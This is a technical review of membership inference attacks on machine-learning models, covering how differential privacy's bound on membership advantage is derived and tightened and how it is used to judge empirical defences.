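# Differential privacy's bound on membership advantage as a yardstick for defences against membership inference

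## Membership inference, differential privacy and three ways to use the bound

A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. The attacker already has the record, such as a patient's file, a photograph or a shopping history. The idea is older than its use on neural networks. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), Homer and colleagues first described such attacks for statistics on genomic data.

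Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a training algorithm can satisfy, and it puts a provable limit on how well any membership inference attack can do. Researchers state the limit as a bound on "membership advantage", a score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. Many other defences, called empirical, come with no proof. Their designers try to keep the model accurate, run the known attacks against it and report that the attacks do badly. The bound holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, which makes it attractive as a yardstick for empirical defences, but it is much less clear whether it can measure them.

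### Why membership can be sensitive

Learning that someone is in a model's training data often reveals nothing else about them. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, accept that it may be harmless when the model covers the general population. But it can reveal a diagnosis when the model covers one patient group. Their example is a model that predicts from routine blood tests how well immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data has cancer, so identifying someone as a member reveals their diagnosis.

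Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, accept that such cases exist but think the worry is overblown. They argue that inferring membership threatens privacy only when the training set itself links people to something confidential and the attacker can be nearly certain of the answer, because otherwise the person can deny it. They reviewed the best-known attacks and concluded that these are weak threats under realistic conditions, and that defending against them leads developers to give up accuracy for little benefit.

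Membership inference has a second use, to which that criticism does not apply. In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) agree that revealing membership alone is usually not a serious harm, but they treat the attack as a proxy for how much a model reveals about individual records in general, because it is simple to define, fairly easy to measure and tracks that broader leakage.

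### The membership experiment

Scoring an attacker requires a game with fixed rules. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2018) define one in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* as follows.

1. A challenger draws a training set of n records at random from a population.
2. The challenger trains a model on it.
3. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record at random from the training set; on tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the population.
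4. The attacker receives that record, access to the model, the number n and a description of the population.
5. The attacker answers "member" or "non-member" and wins if the answer matches the coin.

The record is drawn from the same population whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the record alone doesn't reveal the result. Any accuracy the attacker achieves above chance must come from the model.

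The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members whom the attacker calls members. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members whom the attacker calls members. Membership advantage is TPR minus FPR, which equals twice the attacker's probability of winning the game, minus one.

Suppose the game runs 2,000 times, with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The attacker says "member" for 300 of the members and 100 of the non-members. The true positive rate (TPR) is 0.30 and the false positive rate (FPR) is 0.10, so the advantage is the difference, 0.20. Accuracy gives the same result, since the attacker is right 300 + 900 = 1,200 times out of 2,000, or 60%, and 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.20.

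A more cautious attacker who says "member" for 201 members and one non-member also has an advantage of 0.20. Jebreel and colleagues consider the case where only one in ten of the records an attacker tests is a member, a proportion they regard as generous to the attacker. In that case, only a quarter of the first attacker's accusations are correct, compared with about 96% of the cautious attacker's. Since both have the same advantage, anyone who cares about the certainty of the accusations has to look at TPR at a very low FPR as well.

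The score also averages over people, since the challenger picks the member at random. For each of seven clinical datasets, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, then compared the models trained with each record to those trained without it. The attack barely beat guessing over all records together, but it succeeded almost every time for a small group of patients. With a large image model on a dermatology dataset, this group was about one patient in ten, counting each image as one patient. For each of these images, a model trained on it was more confident about it than a model trained without it in at least 95% of comparisons.

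### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy starts from a different comparison, between two training runs whose data differ in one record. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the now standard definition. A randomised training algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

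Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Neighbouring datasets differ in one record. Abadi and colleagues take this to mean that one dataset contains a record the other lacks, while Yeom and colleagues swap one record for another. A swap is a removal plus an addition, so a guarantee of ε for adding or removing a record may weaken to as much as 2ε for a swap.

ε limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any outcome of training. At ε = 0 the record makes no difference. At ε = 1 its presence can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, at ε = 2 about 7.4 times, and at ε = 8 about 3,000 times. The term δ is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed this limit, and Abadi and colleagues advise keeping it below one divided by the number of records. In practice, ε is often larger than in these examples. NIST gives ε = 19.61 for the 2020 US Census release, which corresponds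 to a factor of more than 300 million. A guarantee this weak formally rules out very little, although the actual leakage may be far smaller.

Differential privacy's guarantee covers anything that comes out of training, including the weights, each prediction computed from them, and an attacker's verdict on a record. It therefore limits how far TPR can exceed FPR. The resulting limit on advantage, the generic bound, depends only on ε and δ: (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), or about 0.46 at ε = 1 when δ is negligible.

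Differential privacy's guarantee is much stronger than a measured advantage because it holds for each record separately, including the unusual ones that an average hides. It also assumes a powerful attacker, who in Abadi and colleagues' analysis can know the training procedure, read the model's parameters and control some or even all of the other training data.

### Training with noise, and what it costs

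Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step takes a random batch of examples, computes for each one the change in the weights that would reduce the model's error on it (the gradient), and uses the average of these changes to update the weights. DP-SGD, the private version from Abadi and colleagues, alters this in three steps.

- **Clip.** The algorithm computes each example's gradient separately and shrinks any gradient longer than a threshold C to length C. No single record can then push the weights harder than C.
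- **Add noise.** To the sum of the clipped gradients the algorithm adds random Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is a multiple σ of C, and then divides by the batch size. One record's push disappears into noise of comparable or larger size.
- **Account.** Every step leaks a little, and a procedure called a privacy accountant adds up the leakage over the whole run into a total ε for a chosen δ.

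The ε reported for a model is a proven upper limit, and the true leakage can be well below it. Abadi and colleagues calculated ε for a run of 10,000 steps in which each batch held 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. The best earlier theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34. Their own accounting method gave ε ≈ 1.26 for the same run because its analysis was tighter.

Noise and clipping both reduce accuracy. Noise makes the direction of each weight update less accurate, and clipping limits the influence of the examples with the largest gradients, which tend to be the unusual ones. Some of the loss may be unavoidable, because Feldman proved, in work that NIST summarises, that near-optimal accuracy can require a model to memorise training labels. The standard remedy is to use bigger batches, which spread the noise over more examples. According to Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement, noise also makes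 training less stable, and the larger batches require considerably more computation.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters, trained from scratch with differential privacy at ε ≤ 2, using batches of about 518,000 text sequences on 2,048 chips. The model answered 52% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 11% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA. Google's non-private Gemma 3 of the same size answered 71% and 40%. Not all of the gap with Gemma 3 is due to privacy, because VaultGemma follows the recipe of the older Gemma 2. Its developers compare its performance with that of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, and estimate that private training is roughly five years behind non-private training. They also looked for training text that the model would reproduce and found none, while every non-private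 Gemma model reproduced some.

### Shadow models

An attacker who has only a model and a record has no labelled examples of member and non-member outputs to learn from. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) produced such examples by building imitations of the target, which they called shadow models.

The attacker gathers data that resembles the target's training data and uses it to train several "shadow models" in the same way as the target. If the target's design is secret, the attacker pays the same commercial service to train them. Because the attacker chose the data, they know which records went into each shadow model. The attacker queries each shadow model with the records it was trained on and an equal number of others, and labels the answers "in" or "out". Each answer is a list of probabilities, one for each class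 the model can predict. The attacker then trains an attack model on these labelled answers to learn how outputs on members differ from outputs on non-members. Finally, the attacker queries the target with the record in question and passes the answer to the attack model.

Data similar to the target's training data is the hardest thing for an attacker to get. Shokri and colleagues showed that an attacker can build a substitute by querying the target, starting with a random record, changing a few features at a time and keeping the changes that make the target more confident in a chosen class.

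They tested the attack on models that Google's and Amazon's services had trained on 10,000 shopping records with 100 classes of customer. They report a median "accuracy" of 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon, where guessing scores 50%. The detailed results show that this "accuracy" is precision, the share of records labelled as members that really were members, and that the attacker caught nearly every member. With equal numbers of members and non-members, a precision of 0.74 and a TPR near 1 imply that the attacker also labelled about 35 of every 100 non-members as members, for an advantage of about 0.65. The Google figure gives an advantage of about 0.94. The attack was weaker on records of hospital stays in Texas, with precision above 0.7 for half of the 100 classes.

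These models were badly overfitted by today's standards. The hospital model classified 66% of its training records correctly and 51% of new ones, and attack models detect this kind of gap. Shokri's attacker also needed similar data and the same training method, but *ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) dropped these requirements one by one.

### Seeing outputs and seeing weights

Shokri's attacker had output-only (or "black-box") access, meaning it could submit a record and read the answer but could not look inside the model. An attacker with weight access ("white-box") holds the model file and can compute anything from it, including gradients. Many commercial language-model services return even less than Shokri's attacker received, sometimes only the text without any probabilities, according to *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026). Developers now publish the full weights of many models,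 so *ImpMIA* (2025) treats weight access as increasingly realistic.

Researchers still disagree about how much access to a model's weights helps an attacker. In 2019 Sablayrolles and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the best possible attack needs only the model's outputs, which discouraged work on other attacks. Suri and colleagues showed that these conditions don't hold for ordinary SGD. The proof assumed that the probability of ending up with given weights depends only on the training loss (the model's total error on its training data). With SGD, it also depends on the gradient and curvature of the loss, which can't be computed without the weights.

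They built an attack on this theory and compared it with LiRA, a strong output-only attack that relies on many shadow models. On a small network trained on shopping records, at a false positive rate of 1%, their attack identified 13.7% of members and LiRA identified 4.7%. LiRA did slightly better on a simple task with handwritten digits. The comparison favours the new attack because it requires knowledge of every other record in the training set. Its performance collapses without that knowledge, so its use is mostly limited to auditors inside the company. In a smaller test on shopping records, it still beat one output-only attack that had the same knowledge, so access to the weights does seem to help.

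### Three readings of the bound

The generic bound can serve as a yardstick in three ways. First, it caps the advantage of every attack on a model trained with differential privacy, so an evaluator can measure how close real attacks come to the cap. Second, an evaluator can take the advantage that an attacker achieved against an empirical defence and find the ε whose cap would equal it, which raises the question of whether such an "equivalent ε" means anything. Third, an evaluator can attack a differentially private model and a model protected by a rival defence, at equal accuracy, and see which leaks less.

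## How the bound is derived and how tight it is

All three readings depend on how close the generic bound is to the best result an attacker could achieve. The bound is the lowest that can be proved from a model's ε and δ alone, but someone who also knows how much noise the developer added during training can often show that the true limit is less than half as high.

### The original proof

Yeom and colleagues proved the first bound, which covers the case δ = 0. If a model is trained with ε-differential privacy, no attacker's advantage in their membership game can exceed e^ε − 1. The proof has three steps.

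1. Pick a record z from the training set and draw a fresh record z′ from the population. In the non-member case of the game, the attacker sees z′ together with a model trained on z and the other n − 1 records. Since z and z′ are random draws from the same population, exchanging their names changes no probability. The non-member case is therefore equivalent to one where the attacker sees z together with a model trained on z′ and the other n − 1 records.
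2. Both cases now concern the same record z. In the member case the training data contain z, and in the non-member case they contain z′ in its place. These two datasets differ in one record, so they are neighbours, and differential privacy limits how much the resulting models can differ.
3. For a given z, the attacker answers "member" for some models and "non-member" for the rest. The models that get the answer "member" form a set, and the ε inequality holds for every set. So the probability of a "member" answer in the member case, which is TPR, is at most e^ε times its probability in the non-member case, which is FPR.

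This gives TPR ≤ e^ε·FPR. Subtracting FPR from both sides gives an advantage of at most (e^ε − 1)·FPR, and since FPR can't exceed 1, the advantage can't exceed e^ε − 1. (Yeom and colleagues count the "non-member" answers instead, which leads to the same result.)

The bound is useful only for very small ε, because it reaches 1, the largest possible advantage, at ε = ln 2 (about 0.69). It is loose because the last step of the derivation sets the false positive rate to 1, and an attacker with that rate calls everyone a member and has an advantage of zero. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, add that the bound doesn't apply when δ is above zero, which is the usual case in private deep learning.

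### The generic bound

Erlingsson and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, fixed both problems. With δ included, step 3 gives

TPR ≤ e^ε·FPR + δ.

Rearranged, this gives a minimum for FPR. An attacker who catches every member must also misclassify at least a fraction e^(−ε)(1 − δ) of the non-members, which is about 37% at ε = 1 when δ is negligible. The advantage is therefore at most 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ), which stays below 1 however large ε is.

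That is still too generous to the attacker, because differential privacy works in both directions. Either of the two neighbouring datasets can stand on the left of the inequality, and the models that get the answer "non-member" also form a set. This gives a mirror image:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε·(1 − TPR) + δ.

An attacker who catches every member has a TPR of 1, so the right-hand side shrinks to δ and FPR must be at least 1 − δ, which means accusing practically everyone. So the attacker in Erlingsson and colleagues' limit, who catches every member at ε = 1 while accusing only 37% of non-members, can't exist.

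Adding the two inequalities and writing A for the advantage TPR − FPR gives

1 + A ≤ e^ε·(1 − A) + 2δ,

and solving for A gives the generic bound:

A ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues proved the bound in this form in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020). The table compares the three limits at δ = 0.

| ε | Yeom and colleagues: e^ε − 1 | Erlingsson and colleagues: 1 − e^(−ε) | Generic bound |
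|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 1 | no limit (1.72) | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 2 | no limit (6.39) | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 4 | no limit (53.6) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 8 | no limit (2,980) | 0.9997 | 0.999 |

Humphries and colleagues conclude that an ε between 0.01 and 0.1 defeats membership inference completely, an ε around 1 gives intermediate protection, and an ε of 10 or more guarantees nothing in the worst case. Developers usually choose values in the upper part of that scale. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) gives 2 to 10 as a typical recommended range, where the generic bound on membership advantage is at least 0.76.

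Nobody can lower the generic bound using ε and δ alone. An algorithm that checks only whether one particular person is in the data, then publishes the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the false answer otherwise, satisfies ε-differential privacy exactly. An attacker who believes the published answer has an advantage of (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). The derivation also loses no information. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2022) restates a theorem that an algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if the two inequalities hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every possible attacker.

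### Why the ceiling is the same for every attacker

The proof covers any method of attack because it needs only the set of models on which the attacker would say "member". Every attack defines such a set, whether it trains shadow models, reads gradients or looks only at the predicted label. If the attack makes random choices, the inequality holds for each outcome of those choices and therefore on average.

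An attacker who knows less has fewer sets to choose from, and the inequality already covered all of them. So more people could carry out an attack that needs less knowledge of the model, but the bound doesn't change. Such an attack also can't show that the bound is wrong, unless the developer made a mistake in the privacy calculation or the code.

An attacker's extra knowledge doesn't raise the bound either. Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and Strufe (2024), in *Analysis and Measurement of Attack Resilience of Differential Privacy*, distinguish a weak attacker, who knows the population and has access to the model, from a strong attacker, who knows every training record but one and the only two values the last record could have. Humphries and colleagues' proof covers the strong attacker. It also covers the weak one if the training records are independent draws from the population, which is often not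 true of real datasets.

The bound holds even if the developer tries to leak membership, as long as training satisfies differential privacy. Yeom and colleagues designed a training procedure that uses a secret key to compute a few artificial examples from each real record and adds them to the training data. Networks trained this way generalise almost as well as normal ones, but anyone with the key can query them on the artificial examples and identify members almost perfectly. A procedure that leaks this much can't satisfy differential privacy with a small ε.

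### Replacing a record or adding one

The first step of Yeom and colleagues' proof replaces one record with another, so the ε in the formula must be the one for replacing a record. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues call this "bounded" differential privacy and the version for adding or removing a record "unbounded". Developers who use DP-SGD usually report the add-or-remove ε, which is the smaller of the two.

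A swap is a removal plus an addition, so the replacement ε can be as much as twice the reported add-or-remove ε, and δ grows to (1 + e^ε)δ. For a model with a reported ε of 1, the generic bound in Yeom and colleagues' game is therefore 0.76, whereas using the reported ε without conversion would give 0.46. At a reported ε of 4, the conversion raises the bound from 0.96 to 0.999.

The alternative is to change the game so that the challenger tosses a coin to decide whether to train with the disputed record or without it, as Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2022) do in *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms*. The add-or-remove ε then goes directly into the formula. They convert results from this game to the replacement game by doubling the advantage, which always gives a valid bound but can give a loose one. At ε = 1, doubling the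 advantage gives 0.92, while doubling ε gives 0.76.

The rules of the membership inference game can change the advantage by another factor of two. Suppose only two records are possible and the challenger draws the "non-member" at random from both. Half of those draws pick the record used in training, and the attacker can't gain any advantage from those rounds, so their advantage can't exceed 0.5. If the attacker instead has to say which of the two records the challenger used, a perfect attacker has an advantage of 1. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues prove that the advantage in the second version is exactly twice that in the first, for the same attack on the same model.

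### What a single value of ε leaves out

The generic bound has to hold for the worst algorithm with a given ε and δ. DP-SGD, which adds Gaussian noise, leaks much less than the worst algorithm does.

Suppose a hospital sums a value between 0 and 1 for each of its patients, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and publishes only the result. One patient can change the sum by at most 1 (its "sensitivity"). An attacker wants to know whether the sum includes a patient whose value is 1, and already knows all the other values. After subtracting those, the attacker has a random draw from a bell curve centred on 1 if the sum includes the patient and on 0 if it doesn't.

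The advantage is largest when the attacker says "member" whenever the remainder is above one half. TPR is then Φ(1/2) ≈ 0.69, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and FPR is about 0.31. The advantage is therefore 2Φ(1/2) − 1, or about 0.38.

The route through ε gives a very different answer. Jayaraman and colleagues quote an exact formula for Gaussian noise. With sensitivity 1 and noise 1, the release is (ε, δ)-differentially private for every ε, with

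δ = Φ(1/2 − ε) − e^ε·Φ(−1/2 − ε).

At the usual δ = 0.00001 this gives ε ≈ 4.4, for which the generic bound on advantage is 0.975. The hospital would conclude that its release may expose the patient almost completely, although even the best possible attacker is wrong 31% of the time.

The generic formula is correct, and its bound is loose because of the choice of δ. The formula for Gaussian noise gives a family of (ε, δ) pairs that all hold for the same release, and each pair yields a different bound.

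| ε | δ | Generic bound on advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.383 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.77 |
| 4.4 | 0.00001 | 0.975 |

With ε = 0 the generic bound equals δ, which is the exact limit on the attacker's advantage. When δ is very small, ε has to cover the far end of the bell curve, where an outcome can be 80 times as likely with the patient as without. Such outcomes almost never happen, so an attacker's average success depends on the ordinary outcomes in the middle, where the two curves mostly overlap.

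A trade-off curve keeps the information that a single pair throws away. It gives, for every FPR, the highest TPR that any attacker can reach. (Statisticians usually plot the share of missed members instead.) For Gaussian noise σ and sensitivity 1, the curve is

TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + 1/σ),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. For an algorithm about which only ε and δ are known, the curve consists of the two inequalities behind the generic bound. In the hospital example, an attacker with an FPR of 1% can catch at most 9% of members according to the exact curve and 80% according to the pair (4.4, 0.00001). At an FPR of 0.1% the limits are 1.8% and 8%. At one false accusation in 100,000 they are almost the same, 0.05% and 0.08%. So an ε stated at a tiny δ is a reasonable guide to what a very cautious attacker can do and a poor guide to advantage.

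The same calculation shows how much the generic bound overstates the risk from one Gaussian release at each ε, with δ = 0.00001.

| ε | Noise needed (sensitivity 1) | Generic bound | Exact limit on advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.999 | 0.60 |

### Bounds for DP-SGD

DP-SGD releases thousands of noisy sums, one per training step, and each record contributes only to the steps whose random batch contains it. Mahloujifar and colleagues worked out the exact limit on advantage for this process in their add-or-remove game.

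The proof starts with the simpler case in which every batch contains the whole dataset. At the last training step, the record can shift the clipped sum by at most the clipping threshold. The proof replaces this step with the worst case, two bell curves whose centres are exactly that far apart, which can only help the attacker. The replacement doesn't depend on anything earlier in training, so it can move to the front of the sequence, and the same argument then applies to the new last step. Repeating this for all T steps shows that together they leak no more than a single release with √T times the sensitivity. With the noise σ measured in units of the clipping threshold, as before, the advantage is at most 2Φ(√T/(2σ)) − 1.

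Random batches make the attacker's job harder because the record is used at each step only with probability q. The attacker must tell pure noise from a mixture of bell curves, one for each possible pattern of steps in which the record was used. No simple formula is known for the limit on the attacker's advantage, so Mahloujifar and colleagues estimate it by simulation.

For a DP-SGD setting with ε = 4, a tighter analysis gives a maximum advantage of about 0.36, compared with about 0.97 from the generic bound. This matches the figure for a single Gaussian release at ε = 4, because the combined effect of many small noisy steps is very close to that of one such release. In the replacement game, the limit would be up to twice as high, or 0.72, which is still well below the generic bound.

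They also trained models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with various amounts of noise. At any given accuracy, their analysis gave a smaller upper bound on advantage than the generic one. The models were the same, so the improvement did not reduce accuracy.

An evaluator can use this method only if they know the noise level, the probability that a record enters a batch and the number of steps, so a published ε alone isn't enough. The developer must actually have sampled the batches at random and fixed the noise level in advance, since the proof doesn't extend to noise that the developer adjusts during training.

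Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*, need the same three numbers but no simulation. They approximate the mixture of bell curves by a single one. In the replacement game, the maximum advantage is then roughly

2Φ(q√T/σ) − 1.

Abadi and colleagues' run has 10,000 steps, with 1% of the data in each batch and σ = 4. Here q√T/σ is 0.25, so the maximum advantage is about 0.20. The generic bound calculated from ε is much higher, at 0.85, using their ε of 1.26 doubled to 2.52 for replacement.

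The approximation's error grows as the noise shrinks. Cherubin and colleagues compared their formula with a slower, essentially exact numerical method, using batches containing 0.1% of the data. With σ of at least 1, the error stayed within 0.01 for up to 50 passes through the data and reached about 0.02 at 100 passes. The error was large for σ below 1, and they advise against using the formula in that range. This excludes many of the weakly private models whose ε is hardest to interpret, and the simulation is the better tool for these.

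The formula is quick to compute, so a developer can use it to plan a training run. For example, a developer who wants an advantage of at most 0.02 after 5,000 steps, meaning an attacker guesses right at most 51% of the time, must set q to about 0.00035 times σ.

A limit on advantage implies only that TPR can't exceed FPR plus the advantage, which is a crude limit at a low FPR. Cherubin and colleagues compared this with the full trade-off curve for a model with a maximum advantage of about 0.03. At an FPR of 10%, the limits on TPR were 12.8% from the advantage and 11.3% from the curve. At 1%, they were 3.8% and 1.2%. An evaluator concerned with confident accusations of membership therefore needs the whole curve, which takes longer to compute.

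Both teams assume an attacker who sees the model after every training step, but real attackers usually see only the finished model. Cherubin and colleagues tried to prove a tighter bound for attackers with this limited access, but failed.

### How certain an accuser can be

Advantage doesn't account for how rare members are among the people an attacker might accuse, such as the patients of one hospital in a whole city. Jayaraman and colleagues therefore used the trade-off curve to derive a limit on precision, the share of accusations that are correct. At ε = 5, with an FPR of 1% and 100 non-members for every member, the advantage can be as high as 0.98, but the precision can't exceed about 50%.

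Their limit depends on the attacker's FPR. Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Membership Inference*, found one that doesn't, for δ = 0. They assume that the developer chooses the training set from a larger pool, including each record independently with probability p. Before seeing the model, the attacker's odds that a given record is a member are p to 1 − p. Every possible training set with the record has a counterpart that lacks only that record, and differential privacy limits how much better the model can fit one than the other. Seeing the model can therefore multiply the odds by at most e^ε, which gives

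precision ≤ 1/(1 + e^(−ε)·(1 − p)/p).

At ε = 2 the limit is 88% if the developer uses half of the pool and 6.9% if it uses one record in a hundred. A company with far more data than it needs could get a strong guarantee from a moderate ε by training on a random sample and keeping the selection secret. The published version, *From Differential Privacy to Bounds on Membership Inference* (2024), mainly argues that training on less data can protect against membership inference with a smaller loss of accuracy than lowering ε.

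Thudi and colleagues tested this with LiRA, a strong attack that uses only the model's outputs, on image models trained with DP-SGD. The sampling probability affected the attack's precision more than ε did. Part of this effect is trivial, because an attacker who labels every example a member has precision p, which falls with the sampling probability. LiRA improved on that attacker most at intermediate sampling probabilities.

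The precision limit fails when δ is above zero, as it is in DP-SGD. Thudi and colleagues give an example with a tiny model, one training step and noise chosen to satisfy (1, 0.00001)-differential privacy. An attacker who accuses only when the final weight is extremely low can get precision arbitrarily close to 100%. The example matters little in practice, because even 95% precision requires a normal draw about 12 standard deviations from the centre, which practically never happens. Thudi and colleagues restore the limit by adding a term that depends on how often the attacker accuses a member. The new limit is uninformative only for attackers whose rate of accusing members is about as low as δ.

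### Setting the noise by attack success

A developer who wants to limit attacks doesn't need to choose an ε. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* proposes choosing the noise directly from a target for the attacker's advantage, or for a pair of error rates, and shows that the usual method of first choosing ε and δ adds more noise than necessary.

Suppose a developer wants to keep the advantage below 0.1 for a single release with sensitivity 1. The generic bound requires ε = 0.2, which at δ = 0.00001 takes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 16. Under the exact formula for Gaussian noise, about 4 is enough. To use an exact formula, the developer has to know how to compute the attacker's best success at each noise level, so the method works for well-understood algorithms such as DP-SGD. The smaller noise gives a weaker guarantee against the rare outcomes that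 reveal a member with near certainty, which the larger noise would also have limited.

*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) replaces differential privacy with "PAC privacy", which protects a model's answers and keeps its weights secret. The developer picks a random half of a data pool as the training set, computes how much each answer would vary across the possible training sets, and adds more noise to answers that vary more. Answers that barely depend on the choice of training set need very little noise, whereas DP-SGD adds noise for the worst case at every step.

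The guarantee limits mutual information, a measure of how much the answers reveal about which records the developer chose, and a theorem converts this limit into a maximum success rate for any attack. The difficulty is that users can base each question on earlier answers. In Zhu and colleagues' solution, the developer tracks what the answers have revealed so far and adjusts the noise accordingly. They prove that the total leakage then grows only in proportion to the number of questions.

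On CIFAR-10 their system classified 87.79% of images correctly. After it had answered a million queries, an attacker could determine a record's membership with at most 51.08% accuracy, an advantage of about 0.02. To get a model they could publish, they used 210,000 answers from the system to label public images and trained a second model on those labels. The second model classified 91.86% of images correctly and limited the attacker's accuracy to 50.49%.

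Zhu and colleagues describe the million-question guarantee as equivalent to (0.04, 0.00001)-differential privacy, a figure they get by using the generic bound to convert maximum advantage into ε. Under Gaussian noise, the same maximum advantage corresponds to an ε of about 0.17, so the equivalent value depends heavily on the conversion. Differential privacy also holds for any dataset, even if the attacker knows every other record in it, whereas the PAC guarantee assumes that each record had an even chance of selection and that the attacker has learned about the selection only through the model's answers.

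## Attacks that need no shadow models or knowledge of the architecture

The generic bound is the same for every attacker, including those whose attacks need less computation. These attacks matter because few model owners have the resources to train hundreds of copies of their model to test a defence, and many will use whatever attack they can run. If such an attack succeeds, the model leaks, but a failure is weak evidence that it doesn't unless the attack comes close to the strongest one known. At low false positive rates, most attacks that need little computation have not come close.

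### One shadow model

Shokri and colleagues used many shadow models and a separate attack model for each class. In 2019 Salem and colleagues showed that one shadow model and one attack model do about as well. Their attacker needs the target model's output probabilities and some data that resembles its training data.

The attacker splits this data in half, trains the shadow model on one half and keeps the other half as examples of non-members. The rest of the procedure is Shokri's, except that the attack model, a small neural network, takes as input only the three highest probabilities in each answer, in descending order.

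On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, the attack had a precision of 0.95 and a TPR (recall) of 0.95. Half of the test records were members, so its FPR was about 0.05 and its advantage 0.90. Shokri's method, with 10 shadow models and 100 attack models, had a precision of 0.95 and a TPR of 0.94.

The target was easy to attack, however. It classified only 22% of new photographs correctly, and its accuracy on its training photographs was 78 points higher. Simply guessing "member" whenever the model classified a photograph correctly would have given an advantage of 0.78. On Adult, a dataset of personal records where the accuracy gap was only 2 points, the attack's precision and TPR were both around 0.5, about the same as guessing at random.

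The attacker doesn't need to know the target's exact settings. Salem and colleagues attacked a neural network trained on shopping records, using a shadow model with half the target's hidden units, batch size and regularisation. Precision fell from 0.89 to 0.86 and TPR from 0.86 to 0.83. The attack worked badly when the shadow model was a different type of classifier, such as a random forest imitating a neural network.

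An attacker who doesn't know the target model's type can train one shadow model of each common type on the same data and pool their labelled answers to train the attack model. With a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression in the pool, the attack on a neural network had a precision of 0.88 and a TPR of 0.85, about the same as when the attacker knew the type. Against a random forest, the pooled attack had a precision of 0.94 and a TPR of 0.93, compared with a perfect score for an attacker who knew the type. The method assumes the target's type is in the pool.

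### A shadow model trained on unrelated data

The attacker can also do without similar data by training the shadow model on any labelled dataset they have, with the rest of the procedure unchanged. This is possible because the attacker keeps only the three highest probabilities, so the two datasets can have different numbers of classes.

Salem and colleagues trained a shadow model on posts from internet newsgroups and used it to attack a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 photographs. Precision was 0.94 and the true positive rate was 0.93, for an advantage of about 0.87. The attack worked even though a text model can't imitate a photograph classifier, because the shadow model only had to supply examples of how an overfitted classifier's confidence differs between its training records and other records. That difference was similar for text and photographs.

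The boundary between members and non-members isn't similar for every pair of datasets. When the researchers plotted the three highest probabilities for pairs where the transfer worked, members and non-members fell into clusters with a common boundary. For a pair where it failed, handwritten digits and shopping records with ten classes, there were no clear clusters. An attacker who doesn't know which records are members can't check in advance whether the transfer will work.

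The attack also worked on models trained by Google's commercial service. Using a shadow model trained on location records, it reached a precision of 0.80 and a TPR of 0.78 against a classifier of shopping records. Shokri's method for attackers without similar data was to build artificial records by querying the target. This took an average of 156 queries per record and worked only for yes-or-no features.

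### Thresholds without any training

Salem and colleagues' last attacker trains no models. The attacker queries the target model with the record and classifies the record as a member if the highest probability in the output exceeds a threshold.

To set the threshold, the attacker sends the target 1,000 random inputs, such as images with random pixel values. These inputs can't be members, so the attacker assumes that the target's confidence on them resembles its confidence on non-members. The attacker then sets the threshold at the confidence that only 10% of the random inputs exceed. This worked well on most of the datasets, while no fixed threshold, such as a probability of 50%, worked on all of them.

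The researchers also measured the attack's AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The AUC was above 0.8 on several datasets, but the attack was weak on shopping records with ten classes. Its thresholds are also too loose to identify members with confidence. If non-members behaved like random inputs, the attacker would wrongly label one in ten of them as members.

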